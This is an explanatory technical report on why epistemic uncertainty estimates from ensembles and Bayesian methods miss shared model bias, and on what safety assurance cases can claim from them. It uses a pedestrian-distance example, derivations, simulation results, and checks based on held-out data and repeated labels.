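# Incomplete epistemic uncertainty estimates in machine learning and their use in safety assurance

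## What an epistemic uncertainty estimate is and what an assurance case needs from it

Many machine learning systems output an estimate of how wrong each prediction may be. Some of the possible error comes from chance in the world, and some from gaps in what the system learned. An *epistemic uncertainty estimate* is the number a method reports for the error due to those gaps. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers have long written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They now write them for machine learning components too, and the uncertainty estimate is an obvious candidate for evidence.

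*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events, which is why an assurance case needs an estimate of the latter. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is present when the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be found out. Standard training minimizes average error on the training examples, which addresses only risk. The examples may come from the wrong distribution or leave large regions of possible inputs empty. In an empty region, the output depends entirely on assumptions built into the model, and the average error does not reflect this.

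### A pedestrian at twenty metres

Suppose a car has one forward-facing camera. A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, receives each image. For every object, it outputs the probability that the object is a pedestrian and its distance in metres. The braking system acts on both.

Suppose a person stands 20 metres ahead. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so the network has to infer it, largely from how tall the person appears. A short person nearby and a tall person further off can look the same. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Perceiving Humans*, worked out how much this matters. Let $d$ be the true distance, $h$ the person's true height and $\bar h$ the average height that the calculation assumes. The error is then

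$$e = d\,\left|1 - \frac{\bar h}{h}\right|$$

In height statistics from 63,000 European adults, men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, each with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Because of this variation, the expected error in estimating a person's distance from an image is roughly 1 metre at 20 metres, and it grows in proportion to distance. More training images of adults would not remove this error, because the image does not show how tall the person actually is. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and which more training data cannot remove.

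If a child 1.2 metres tall stands in the same spot, the same formula, with an adult average of about 171.5 cm, places the child at 28.6 metres, more than 8 metres too far away. This is a different kind of error, because a network trained on enough children could learn how their proportions differ from those of adults. The uncertainty here is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about the true relation between input and outcome, and that more data or a better model could reduce it.

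The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what inputs the component receives. Adding a second camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) removes most of the ambiguity about the pedestrian's height, though nothing about the pedestrian has changed. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives two everyday examples in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes. Repeated measurements of a table with a ruler will vary, and taking more of them doesn't remove the variation, because the noise comes from the measuring process. A classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat will fail on many cats until it is trained on more cat pictures. Valdenegro-Toro calls aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty", a phrase that has a different meaning below.

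### How a method produces the number

A single network can output a distance and a variance, say 20 metres and 1 square metre. The variance describes the scatter the network learned from its training data. It does not directly measure whether the network learned the right relation between input and distance.

Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by generating several plausible models, giving them all the same image, and reporting how much their predictions differ. The models are supposed to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they do not. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe this mechanism for groups of networks and add that nobody can verify that it works for a particular group and input. All the networks may produce the same wrong answer.

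Each model outputs a probability distribution over distances. A collection of models therefore amounts to a distribution over possible predictive distributions, and researchers call this a *second-order distribution*. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, showed two ways to split its total uncertainty. For a numerical output such as distance, the split uses variance. Write $\theta$ for one plausible model, $x$ for the image and $\hat y$ for the predicted distance:

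$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

The aleatoric estimate is the average of the variances that the models predict. The epistemic estimate is the variance of their mean predictions.

Suppose five networks predict mean distances to the adult of 19.2, 19.8, 20.1, 20.3 and 20.6 metres, with predicted variances that average 1.0 square metre. The variance of the five means is 0.23 square metres, so the total variance is 1.23 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 1.1 metres. The true distance is 20 metres, so the prediction and its uncertainty look reasonable.

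When the child steps out, the five networks, which had no children in their training data, output 28.4, 28.5, 28.6, 28.7 and 28.8 metres. The epistemic estimate drops to 0.02 square metres, a standard deviation of 14 centimetres, while the error is more than 8 metres. The estimate is calculated correctly, but its formula does not include the true distance. Engineers call a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty estimate a *confident error*.

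For a yes-or-no output such as "pedestrian", variance gives way to entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The split becomes

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric estimate. The remaining term, $I$, serves as the epistemic estimate. It is the mutual information between outcome and model, which measures how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) traces the split to a classical result of information theory, and *JUCAL* (2026) still describes mutual information as the widely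 adopted choice.

Three cases show how the epistemic estimate behaves. If every network gives a blurred shape at dusk a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the epistemic estimate is zero. If half the networks output 0.99 and half output 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic estimate is 0.92 bits. If every network outputs 0.01 for an actual pedestrian, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the epistemic estimate is zero, the same as for a lamp post that they all classify correctly.

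Under suitable conditions, the split can show where training data are scarce. Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 training points that clustered in three regions, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic estimate was highest where points were scarce, while the total uncertainty did not identify those regions. In the same experiments, one setting of their approximation gave a split close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling procedure they treat as the gold standard, but two other settings did not. The epistemic estimate therefore depends on how the method generates its plausible models as well as on the formula.

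Methods differ mainly in that step. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. A *Bayesian neural network* begins with a probability distribution over the weights, updates it with the training data, and draws models from the result. Exact updating is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and this method leaves it on during use, so repeated passes over the same image give different answers. *Evidential learning* trains one network to output the parameters of the second-order distribution directly, without sampling.

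Pedestrian systems have used these tools for years. *MonoLoco* (2019), which locates people from a single image, estimates aleatoric uncertainty using a training loss chosen for that purpose and epistemic uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Whether the spread counts as "epistemic uncertainty" depends on what knowledge is missing. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman distinguish five sources in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

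Their scheme starts with $p$, the true relation between images and distances. The next element is $\hat p^*$, the best rule that the chosen type of model could represent. The third is $\bar p^*$, the average of the networks that the training procedure would produce over many training sets and random seeds. The last is the one network that the manufacturer trained and installed in the car.

*Approximation error* is the gap between the truth and the best rule the model can represent. A formula that assigns every pedestrian the same height has a large approximation error, and more data will not reduce it. Many deep networks can in principle represent almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues expect the error to vanish for these networks.

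*Estimation bias* is the gap between the best available rule and the average trained network. It arises because training data are finite and because engineers regularise the network, which means restraining it from fitting every quirk in its examples. With only a few children in the data, regularisation can pull the children's distances towards the adult pattern, whatever the random seed. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention than it gets.

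With $\mathcal{L}$ for the expected loss of a rule, the two gaps add up to the full systematic distance from the truth:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat p^*) - \mathcal{L}(p)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\bar p^*) - \mathcal{L}(\hat p^*)}_{\text{estimation bias}}$$

Jiménez and colleagues call this sum "model uncertainty". Others, including Valdenegro-Toro, use that term for all epistemic uncertainty, so this report uses *model bias* for the sum instead.

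The remaining difference, between the average network and the installed one, is variance, and it has two sources. *Data uncertainty* comes from training on one sample of data rather than another. If the recording cars had driven down different streets in the same city, the network would have been slightly different. *Procedural uncertainty* comes from the random seed, the order of the training images and other randomness in training, and it would persist even with infinite data.

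*Distributional uncertainty* arises when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter.

The 8-metre error for the child at 20 metres could have several of these causes. If the model assumes a fixed height, it is approximation error. If the training set included a few children but regularisation smoothed them away, it is estimation bias. If the recordings come from business districts on weekdays and the car then drives past a school, it is distributional uncertainty. Each cause needs a different fix, and the 14-centimetre spread does not help identify which one applies.

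### The parts of an assurance case

An international standard defines assurance as having good reason to be confident that a claim is true or will come true. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies the standard's definitions to learned components, with camera-based obstacle detection as a leading example. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that some property stays within stated limits. *Evidence* is material that supports the claim, such as test results, analyses, and records of how the engineers chose the data. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, together with its explicit assumptions.

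For the pedestrian component, the top claim might read: "In daylight, on urban roads, at up to 50 km/h, errors of the pedestrian component do not create unreasonable risk." Nobody can test this claim directly, so the engineer splits it into smaller ones, such as that the requirements on the component are complete, that the training data cover the streets in question, and that the component meets its requirements on images it has never processed. The engineer keeps splitting until each claim is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, strategies, evidence and context.

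Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, in a particular role and environment. A one-metre distance error matters much more when the car has four metres to stop than when it has forty. For vehicles, the main part of this context is the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is specified to operate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), it may include limits on weather, surroundings, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In the claim above, "in daylight, on urban roads, at up to 50 km/h" is a very short description of the operational design domain.

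Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator and, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the complete safety case (an assurance case whose top claim concerns safety) for its learned component. They deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal, but the case still contains 34 separate items of evidence, including tests of the complete braking system as well as the accuracy of the network. A case for a real street would have to be larger because the conditions are more demanding than in a simulator.

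Such documents are becoming compulsory in some form. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A requirement in an assurance case has to be precise enough that evidence could show it is not met. Burton and Herd give the example of locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a stated limit on how often the component may miss that tolerance. Bertoni and colleagues calculate that a camera that judges distance from apparent height has an expected error of about 5 per cent of the distance, because adults vary in height. The expected error therefore reaches 20 centimetres at about 4 metres. An engineer can tell from this aleatoric uncertainty alone,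 before considering epistemic uncertainty, that the system needs another sensor or a looser requirement.

### Three levels of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" now refers to three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One is uncertainty about a single input, for example about how far away the person in a given image is. The variance and entropy formulas quantify this uncertainty. They give a number for every frame, many times a second, and the car can react to it, for instance through a *run-time monitor*, a component that monitors the model in operation and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, when the model's output should not be trusted.

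Another is the engineer's uncertainty about the failure rate. Burton and Herd define this rate as the total probability, across the whole operational design domain, of the inputs on which the component violates its requirement. The component is acceptably safe if the rate stays below an agreed limit. No one can compute the rate exactly, because no one fully knows how probable each street scene is. The engineer estimates it from a sample of scenes and commonly gives each scene equal weight, although scenes are not equally probable in real traffic. Varshney adds that a deployed system processes a finite number of cases, so the harm it causes can exceed the long-run average even if the engineer knows that average exactly.

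The third belongs to the assessor, who has to accept or reject the case. The assessor may doubt whether the test images are representative, whether the requirement captures what matters for safety, or whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and will still follow if conditions change, for example if electric scooters fill the cycle lanes. Burton and Herd call this doubt assurance uncertainty. An *assurance deficit* is a specific remaining gap in the grounds for believing a claim. Engineers can record it in the case and argue about how serious it is.

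A low value at one level does not guarantee a low value at the next. Small epistemic estimates on a million frames do not establish a low failure rate unless someone shows that the estimate rises when the errors do. In the example of the five networks and the child, the estimate fell instead. A component can also have a well-measured, low failure rate and per-frame estimates that are useless for spotting the rare failures. And a failure rate with a tight statistical margin will not reassure an assessor who doubts that the test streets resemble the streets where the system will be used.

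The assurance case therefore needs an argument connecting the estimate for a single image to the top claim, but there is no established place for that argument yet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) observes that existing assurance case structures for numerical safety targets rely mainly on statistical testing.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the usual epistemic uncertainty estimates are "fundamentally incomplete". In their view, the estimates miss model bias, because no method has access to the truth needed to measure it, and each method captures only part of the variance. This makes it harder to close the gap between what the estimates provide and what an assurance case needs. The criticism applies to common practice, since the papers behind the most prominent methods have almost 40,000 citations in total. The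 ICML abstract of *Position* still accepts using the estimates in safety-critical decisions, provided that users fully understand the limitations and developers acknowledge them.

Given that condition, the engineer must decide what the assurance case can still claim from such a number. A log file is enough to support the claim that the five networks differ by less than half a metre on 99 per cent of the test images. To claim that the component locates pedestrians to within half a metre, the engineer also needs evidence that the networks do not share a mistake, that their disagreement covers the variance that matters, and that conditions on the road resemble those in the test set. The engineer has to find out how much of that evidence is obtainable, and which weaker claim is defensible where it is not.

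## Checking for systematic model error that the estimate leaves out

A standard equation for prediction error shows why disagreement among networks does not include the mistakes they share, which statisticians call bias.

Let $f(x)$ be the average true distance over all the scenes that would produce image $x$, and let $\sigma^2(x)$ be the variance of the true distance $y$ around that average. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over all the training sets and random seeds the manufacturer might have used. The expected squared error is then

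$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

This follows from writing the error as $(y-f)+(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-\hat f)$ and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new observation is unrelated to the training run and the networks' deviations from their own average cancel out.

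Jiménez and colleagues use a version that works for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose average is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat p)\big] = H(p) + D(p,\bar p^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p^*,\hat p)\big]$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, and $D$, which depends on the chosen loss, measures how far apart two distributions are. The middle term is the generalised bias and the last is the generalised variance.

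The disagreement in an ensemble estimates part of the variance. The formula for the variance does not include the truth, $f$, so adding 8.6 metres to every network's output would not change the disagreement. This is roughly the situation with the child at 20 metres, where the squared bias is about 74 square metres and the variance among the networks is 0.02 square metres.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. They take outcomes that the model considers likely and calculate how implausible those outcomes are in reality. The result splits into the models' average entropy, their disagreement, and a "grounding" term. Entropy and disagreement can be calculated from the models' predictions alone, but the grounding term requires the true distribution. With squared error, the grounding term equals the squared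 difference between the average prediction and the true average.

### How bias ends up in the noise estimate

Training can push bias into the variance that a network outputs along with each distance. The usual training loss for such a network assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. For one example it is

$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance that the network outputs. The fraction penalises errors that are large compared with $\hat\sigma^2$, and the logarithm penalises a large $\hat\sigma^2$. Averaged over the possible outcomes for one image, $(y-\hat f)^2$ equals $\sigma^2+(f-\hat f)^2$. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $\hat\sigma^2$ to zero gives

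$$-\frac{\sigma^2+(f-\hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^4}+\frac{1}{2\hat\sigma^2}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\sigma^2=\sigma^2+(f-\hat f)^2$$

The fitted noise is therefore the true noise plus the squared gap between the true average and the prediction. Jiménez and colleagues give this result in the appendix of their paper. (The formula in their main text has $y$ in place of $f$, which counts the noise twice.)

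Suppose the true noise variance is 1 square metre. The predictions of the networks in a large ensemble vary around their average with a variance of 0.25 square metres, and that average is 5 metres from the true mean. The expected squared difference between a single network's prediction and the true mean is then $5^2+0.25=25.25$ square metres.

| Square metres | Ensemble's output | True value |
|---|---|---|
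| Noise | 26.25 | 1 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| Total | 26.5 | 26.25 |

The total uncertainty is almost right, so a calibration check, which compares the stated uncertainty with the actual errors, would reveal little wrong. But the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is badly wrong. An engineer who trusts it will conclude that the scene is ambiguous and that more training data would not help, when better training could remove nearly all of the error. A run-time monitor that uses only the epistemic estimate would not trigger.

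The derivation assumes that the errors occur during training. If the training data contain no children, errors on children cannot raise the fitted noise, and both estimates can stay low for a child. If the network memorises its training examples, its training errors shrink towards zero and the fitted noise shrinks with them, possibly below the true noise. A surprisingly high noise estimate is therefore a reason to look for bias, but a low estimate does not rule it out.

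### A simulation in which the truth is known

Nobody knows $f$ for real camera images, so Jiménez and colleagues tested their argument on artificial data. They drew inputs between 0 and 1 from a distribution that favours high values (a Beta distribution with parameters 1.2 and 0.5), and generated the outcomes from

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,x^4)$$

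Below $x=0.4$ the data have almost no noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full waves. Above 0.4 the curve falls smoothly, while the noise variance grows from about 0.03 to 1. Only about 18 per cent of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 points has about 18 for learning those waves.

They used eight methods to train models on sets of 50, 100 and 500 points. Most of the networks had four hidden layers of 100 units each. To measure bias, they repeatedly drew new training sets, trained models on each, and compared the average prediction with the true curve.

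In the wavy region, a deep ensemble of ten networks missed much of the curve. Its noise estimate was too high there, even though the true noise was close to zero, and its epistemic estimate was low. With more data the epistemic estimate fell further, while the noise estimate in that region remained too high. Averaged over all test points, the results for 100 and 500 training points were:

| Method | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points | Noise error, 100 points | Noise error, 500 points |
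|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.190 | 0.119 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 | 0.097 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.800 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.179 | 0.129 | 7.870 | 1.936 |
| Evidential regression | 0.269 | 0.168 | 0.751 | 0.967 |
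| Gaussian process | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.152 |

A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on a different random resample of the data. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation are two ways to approximate a Bayesian neural network. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that places a probability distribution directly on functions.

The bias columns give a deviation in the same units as $y$, but an epistemic estimate is a variance, in squared units, so the bias has to be squared before the two are compared. At 100 points, the deep ensemble's bias of 0.147 becomes 0.022, about three times its epistemic estimate of 0.007. Without squaring, the ratio would be 21. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that bias is frequently larger than the epistemic estimate. After squaring, the bias is still larger for five of the eight methods at 100 points, though by smaller margins. The squared figures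 can understate the average squared bias, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

The effect is weaker in their test on real data. They used records of New York taxi trips to predict trip duration, and trained each method on 1 per cent of about 1.2 million trips. They used the noise estimate of five networks trained on all of the trips as a stand-in for the true noise. The methods' noise estimates were furthest from this reference where the predictions were worst, as the derivation implies. However, the deep ensemble's estimate averaged 0.1222 over all test trips, only 0.0004 from the reference. Bias can therefore distort the noise estimate in some regions while hardly changing the average. The test may also understate the problem, because the reference comes from trained networks too, and any bias that remains after training on all of the trips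 affects both the estimate and the reference.

### Why large networks can still be biased

Regularisation is a common source of bias in networks that could represent the truth perfectly well. Suppose a network already has the right rule for adults and only needs to learn a correction $c$ for children, which at 20 metres should be −8.6 metres. Each training image of a child indicates a correction $r_i$, with a noise variance of 1. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large corrections:

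$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-c)^2+\lambda c^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat c=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $r_i$. With 10 images of children and a penalty of $\lambda=30$, the network applies only a quarter of the correction, about −2.2 metres, and still places the child more than 6 metres too far away. Meanwhile, the variance of the correction across training sets falls from 0.1 to about 0.006. The penalty has created a squared bias of about 42 square metres and made the predictions more consistent. Engineers accept this trade because many of the patterns in a training set are accidental, and shrinking those reduces the total error.

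Real networks are more complicated, but weight decay (a penalty on large weights), early stopping and dropout have similar effects. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior distribution over the weights acts as the regulariser. The members of a deep ensemble normally use the same regularisation, so they all shrink the correction in the same way.

Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best rule the model can represent. The argument that bias should disappear with enough data, because a large enough network can fit almost anything, is a good one about this kind of error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses "model bias" for this error alone. More data cannot reduce it, so the remedies the paper lists are to allow a wider class of models, build in better assumptions about the problem, or revise the existing ones.

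Under their definition, a very flexible network has little model bias, and the shrunken correction for children counts as an effect of finite data. But they measure that effect as the distance from the best available rule, not as the scatter of the networks around their own average. The two accounts classify the error differently, but ensemble disagreement doesn't measure it under either one.

The objection is also right that more data usually helps. In the simulation, the deep ensemble's bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100 when the training set grew fivefold. But the number of examples of the case in question is what matters, and adding another million images of adults would still leave only 10 images of children.

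### Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

Language models are a useful test of the objection because they are among the largest networks and train on vast amounts of text. Developers often estimate a language model's certainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. This differs from comparing separately trained networks, because all the answers come from a single set of weights. But both methods have the same weakness, which is that they measure agreement without checking whether the answers are correct.

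Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

They also tested semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Its score was the probability that it rated a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. For one 8-billion-weight model on science questions, it scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The drop follows partly from the definition, since answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy. But a classifier trained on the model's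 internal activations, which does not depend on agreement, also scored lower on self-consistent errors, at 0.79 compared with 0.92 on varying ones.

Errors of this kind also occur with images. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take both images and text, on yes-or-no questions about medical images. With the correct image, the models were right 76 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.87. With an unrelated medical image, accuracy fell to 56 per cent and average confidence rose to 0.90. The models repeated their original answer in 62 per cent of cases, but about 50 per cent would be expected by chance given how often they said yes and no, so the repeated answers are weaker evidence than the confidence. With the correct images, semantic entropy scored only 0.555 at detecting errors.

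These were mostly small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, but larger ones have the problem too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 per cent of its 50 sampled answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. A smaller, exploratory check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence.

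The effect of step-by-step reasoning is less clear. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, although wrong answers were also rarer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its error that varies from sample to sample. The findings are compatible because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions, so asking again is less likely to expose those errors, although there are few of them.

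### Checks with held-out data and experts

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so the engineer needs information from outside the models. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, through held-out validation or domain expertise.

Held-out validation uses images that were not used in training. For each image, the engineer calculates the residual, which is the predicted distance minus the measured distance. Random errors tend to cancel when the engineer averages the residuals with their signs, so an average far from zero indicates bias. If the residuals for children have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average over 25 images has a standard error of 0.2 metres. That is easily precise enough to detect an 8-metre bias, but not to establish that the bias is below 20 centimetres.

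The choice of groups matters, because opposite biases can cancel. A rule that gives every adult a height of 171.5 cm places an average man at 20 metres about 0.7 metres too near and an average woman about 0.8 metres too far away, so the average residual for all adults would be close to zero. But if the engineer tests 100 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will look biased by chance, so any group that does needs a second test on new images.

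Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, show that average accuracy can hide a model's failure on a particular diagnosis. They tested five models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays, balanced by sex, age, finding and correct answer. Two models answered "no" to every question about pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and so missed all 432 positive cases. Two others detected 38 and 67 per cent of these cases. The two models that missed every case also produced fluent explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung but described them as absent.

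Experts can suggest groups that nobody thought to label. For example, someone who understands perspective can predict that a network relying on apparent height will overestimate the distance to anyone whose head is unusually low. For a wheelchair user 20 metres away whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground, the adult-height rule gives about 26.4 metres. The engineer can then stage or collect such scenes and check whether the network makes this error. The prediction needs testing because the network may also use other cues, such as where the wheels touch the road.

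Another check is to remove the evidence the answer should depend on, as Wu and colleagues did with the medical images. If the pedestrian component outputs nearly the same distance after the engineer blanks out the pedestrian, it must be using something else in the scene. This check reveals a shortcut but does not measure the resulting error.

### Using repeated labels to separate noise from bias

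The size of an error does not reveal whether it comes from the model or from a noisy label. Repeated labels can help separate the two. Suppose two people independently label the distance in the same image, and their labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ each equal the true value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The true value cancels when one label is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-y_2)^2\big]=\sigma^2$$

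Half the mean squared difference between the labels is therefore an estimate of the label noise. Subtracting it from the model's mean squared error on held-out images leaves the squared gap between the model and the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-y_2)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat f)^2\big]$$

If all the noise in the earlier example comes from the labels, the noise variance is 1 square metre, half the labels' mean squared difference of 2. The networks' mean squared error is 26.25, which leaves a gap of 25.25, about a hundred times the ensemble's epistemic estimate of 0.25. Almost all of this gap is bias, and the rest is variance.

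A single pair of labels gives a very poor estimate of the noise variance, so the engineer has to average over many images. With Gaussian noise, 200 pairs estimate the variance to within about 10 per cent (one standard error). The errors in the two labels must also be independent. If the labelling software places every pedestrian half a metre too far away, both labels contain the same error and it cancels in their difference. If the same software labelled the training images, the network will have learned the error too, and it will not appear in the held-out residuals either. Finding it requires a different measurement, such as surveyed positions on a test track.

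Even with perfect labels, an estimate of label noise misses the ambiguity of the image. Two lidar readings of the distance to the same pedestrian may differ by only a couple of centimetres, so the estimated label noise is almost zero. But a person of a different height, at a different distance, could look the same in the image, and repeated measurements of one pedestrian do not capture that variation. Subtracting the label noise therefore leaves the ambiguity of the image mixed in with the model's error, so the result is only an upper limit on the gap.

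This makes little difference for a 5-metre bias, where the result is 26.25 instead of 25.25. It matters much more for a network that is as accurate on adults as a single image allows. Its squared error might be 1 square metre, all of it from unknown heights, and after the subtraction the engineer would wrongly count all of that as model error. To avoid this, the engineer needs a separate estimate of the ambiguity, which could come from height statistics, as in the calculation by Bertoni and colleagues, or from photographs of people of different heights, each standing at the distance that makes them look the same size.

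## Finding out which part of the variance a method measures

Epistemic uncertainty includes bias and variance. The variance comes partly from the training data and partly from the training procedure. A method that varies only the random seed does not measure the part that comes from the data.

Suppose the engineer trains two networks on dataset A and two on dataset B, then gives all four the same image. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no other datasets or seeds are possible.

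| Metres | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 20 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Dataset B | 26 | 28 | 27 | 1 |

The mean of the four predictions is 24 metres and their variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10 square metres. Write $D$ for the training set and $\gamma$ for the seed and everything else that is random in training. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{procedural: }1}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid x,D]\big)}_{\text{data: }9}$$

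The data part is 9 square metres because the two dataset means, 21 and 27, are each 3 metres from their average of 24. A deep ensemble trained only on dataset A would give an estimate of 1 square metre, a tenth of the total. In a real project, adding members would make the estimate of the procedural part more precise but would still leave out the data part.

The omission matters more if the car uses the ensemble's average prediction, as is usual. Averaging $M$ independently seeded members divides the procedural variance by $M$ but does not change the data variance. With the same variances and ten members, the average prediction would have a variance of $1/10+9=9.1$ square metres. The ensemble's estimate would still be about 1 square metre, even though averaging removes most of the procedural variance it measures.

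### Retraining on many datasets and seeds

To measure both parts, the engineer has to repeat the data collection as well as the training. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, introduced the *reference distribution* for this purpose. It is the spread of predictions obtained by retraining on many datasets and, in the version that Jiménez and colleagues use, many seeds. The procedure is as follows:

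1. Draw $n_d$ independent datasets from the same source, each as large as the training set under study.
2. Train $n_\gamma$ networks on each dataset, with the same design and settings but different seeds.
3. Run all $n_d\times n_\gamma$ networks on the same test inputs.
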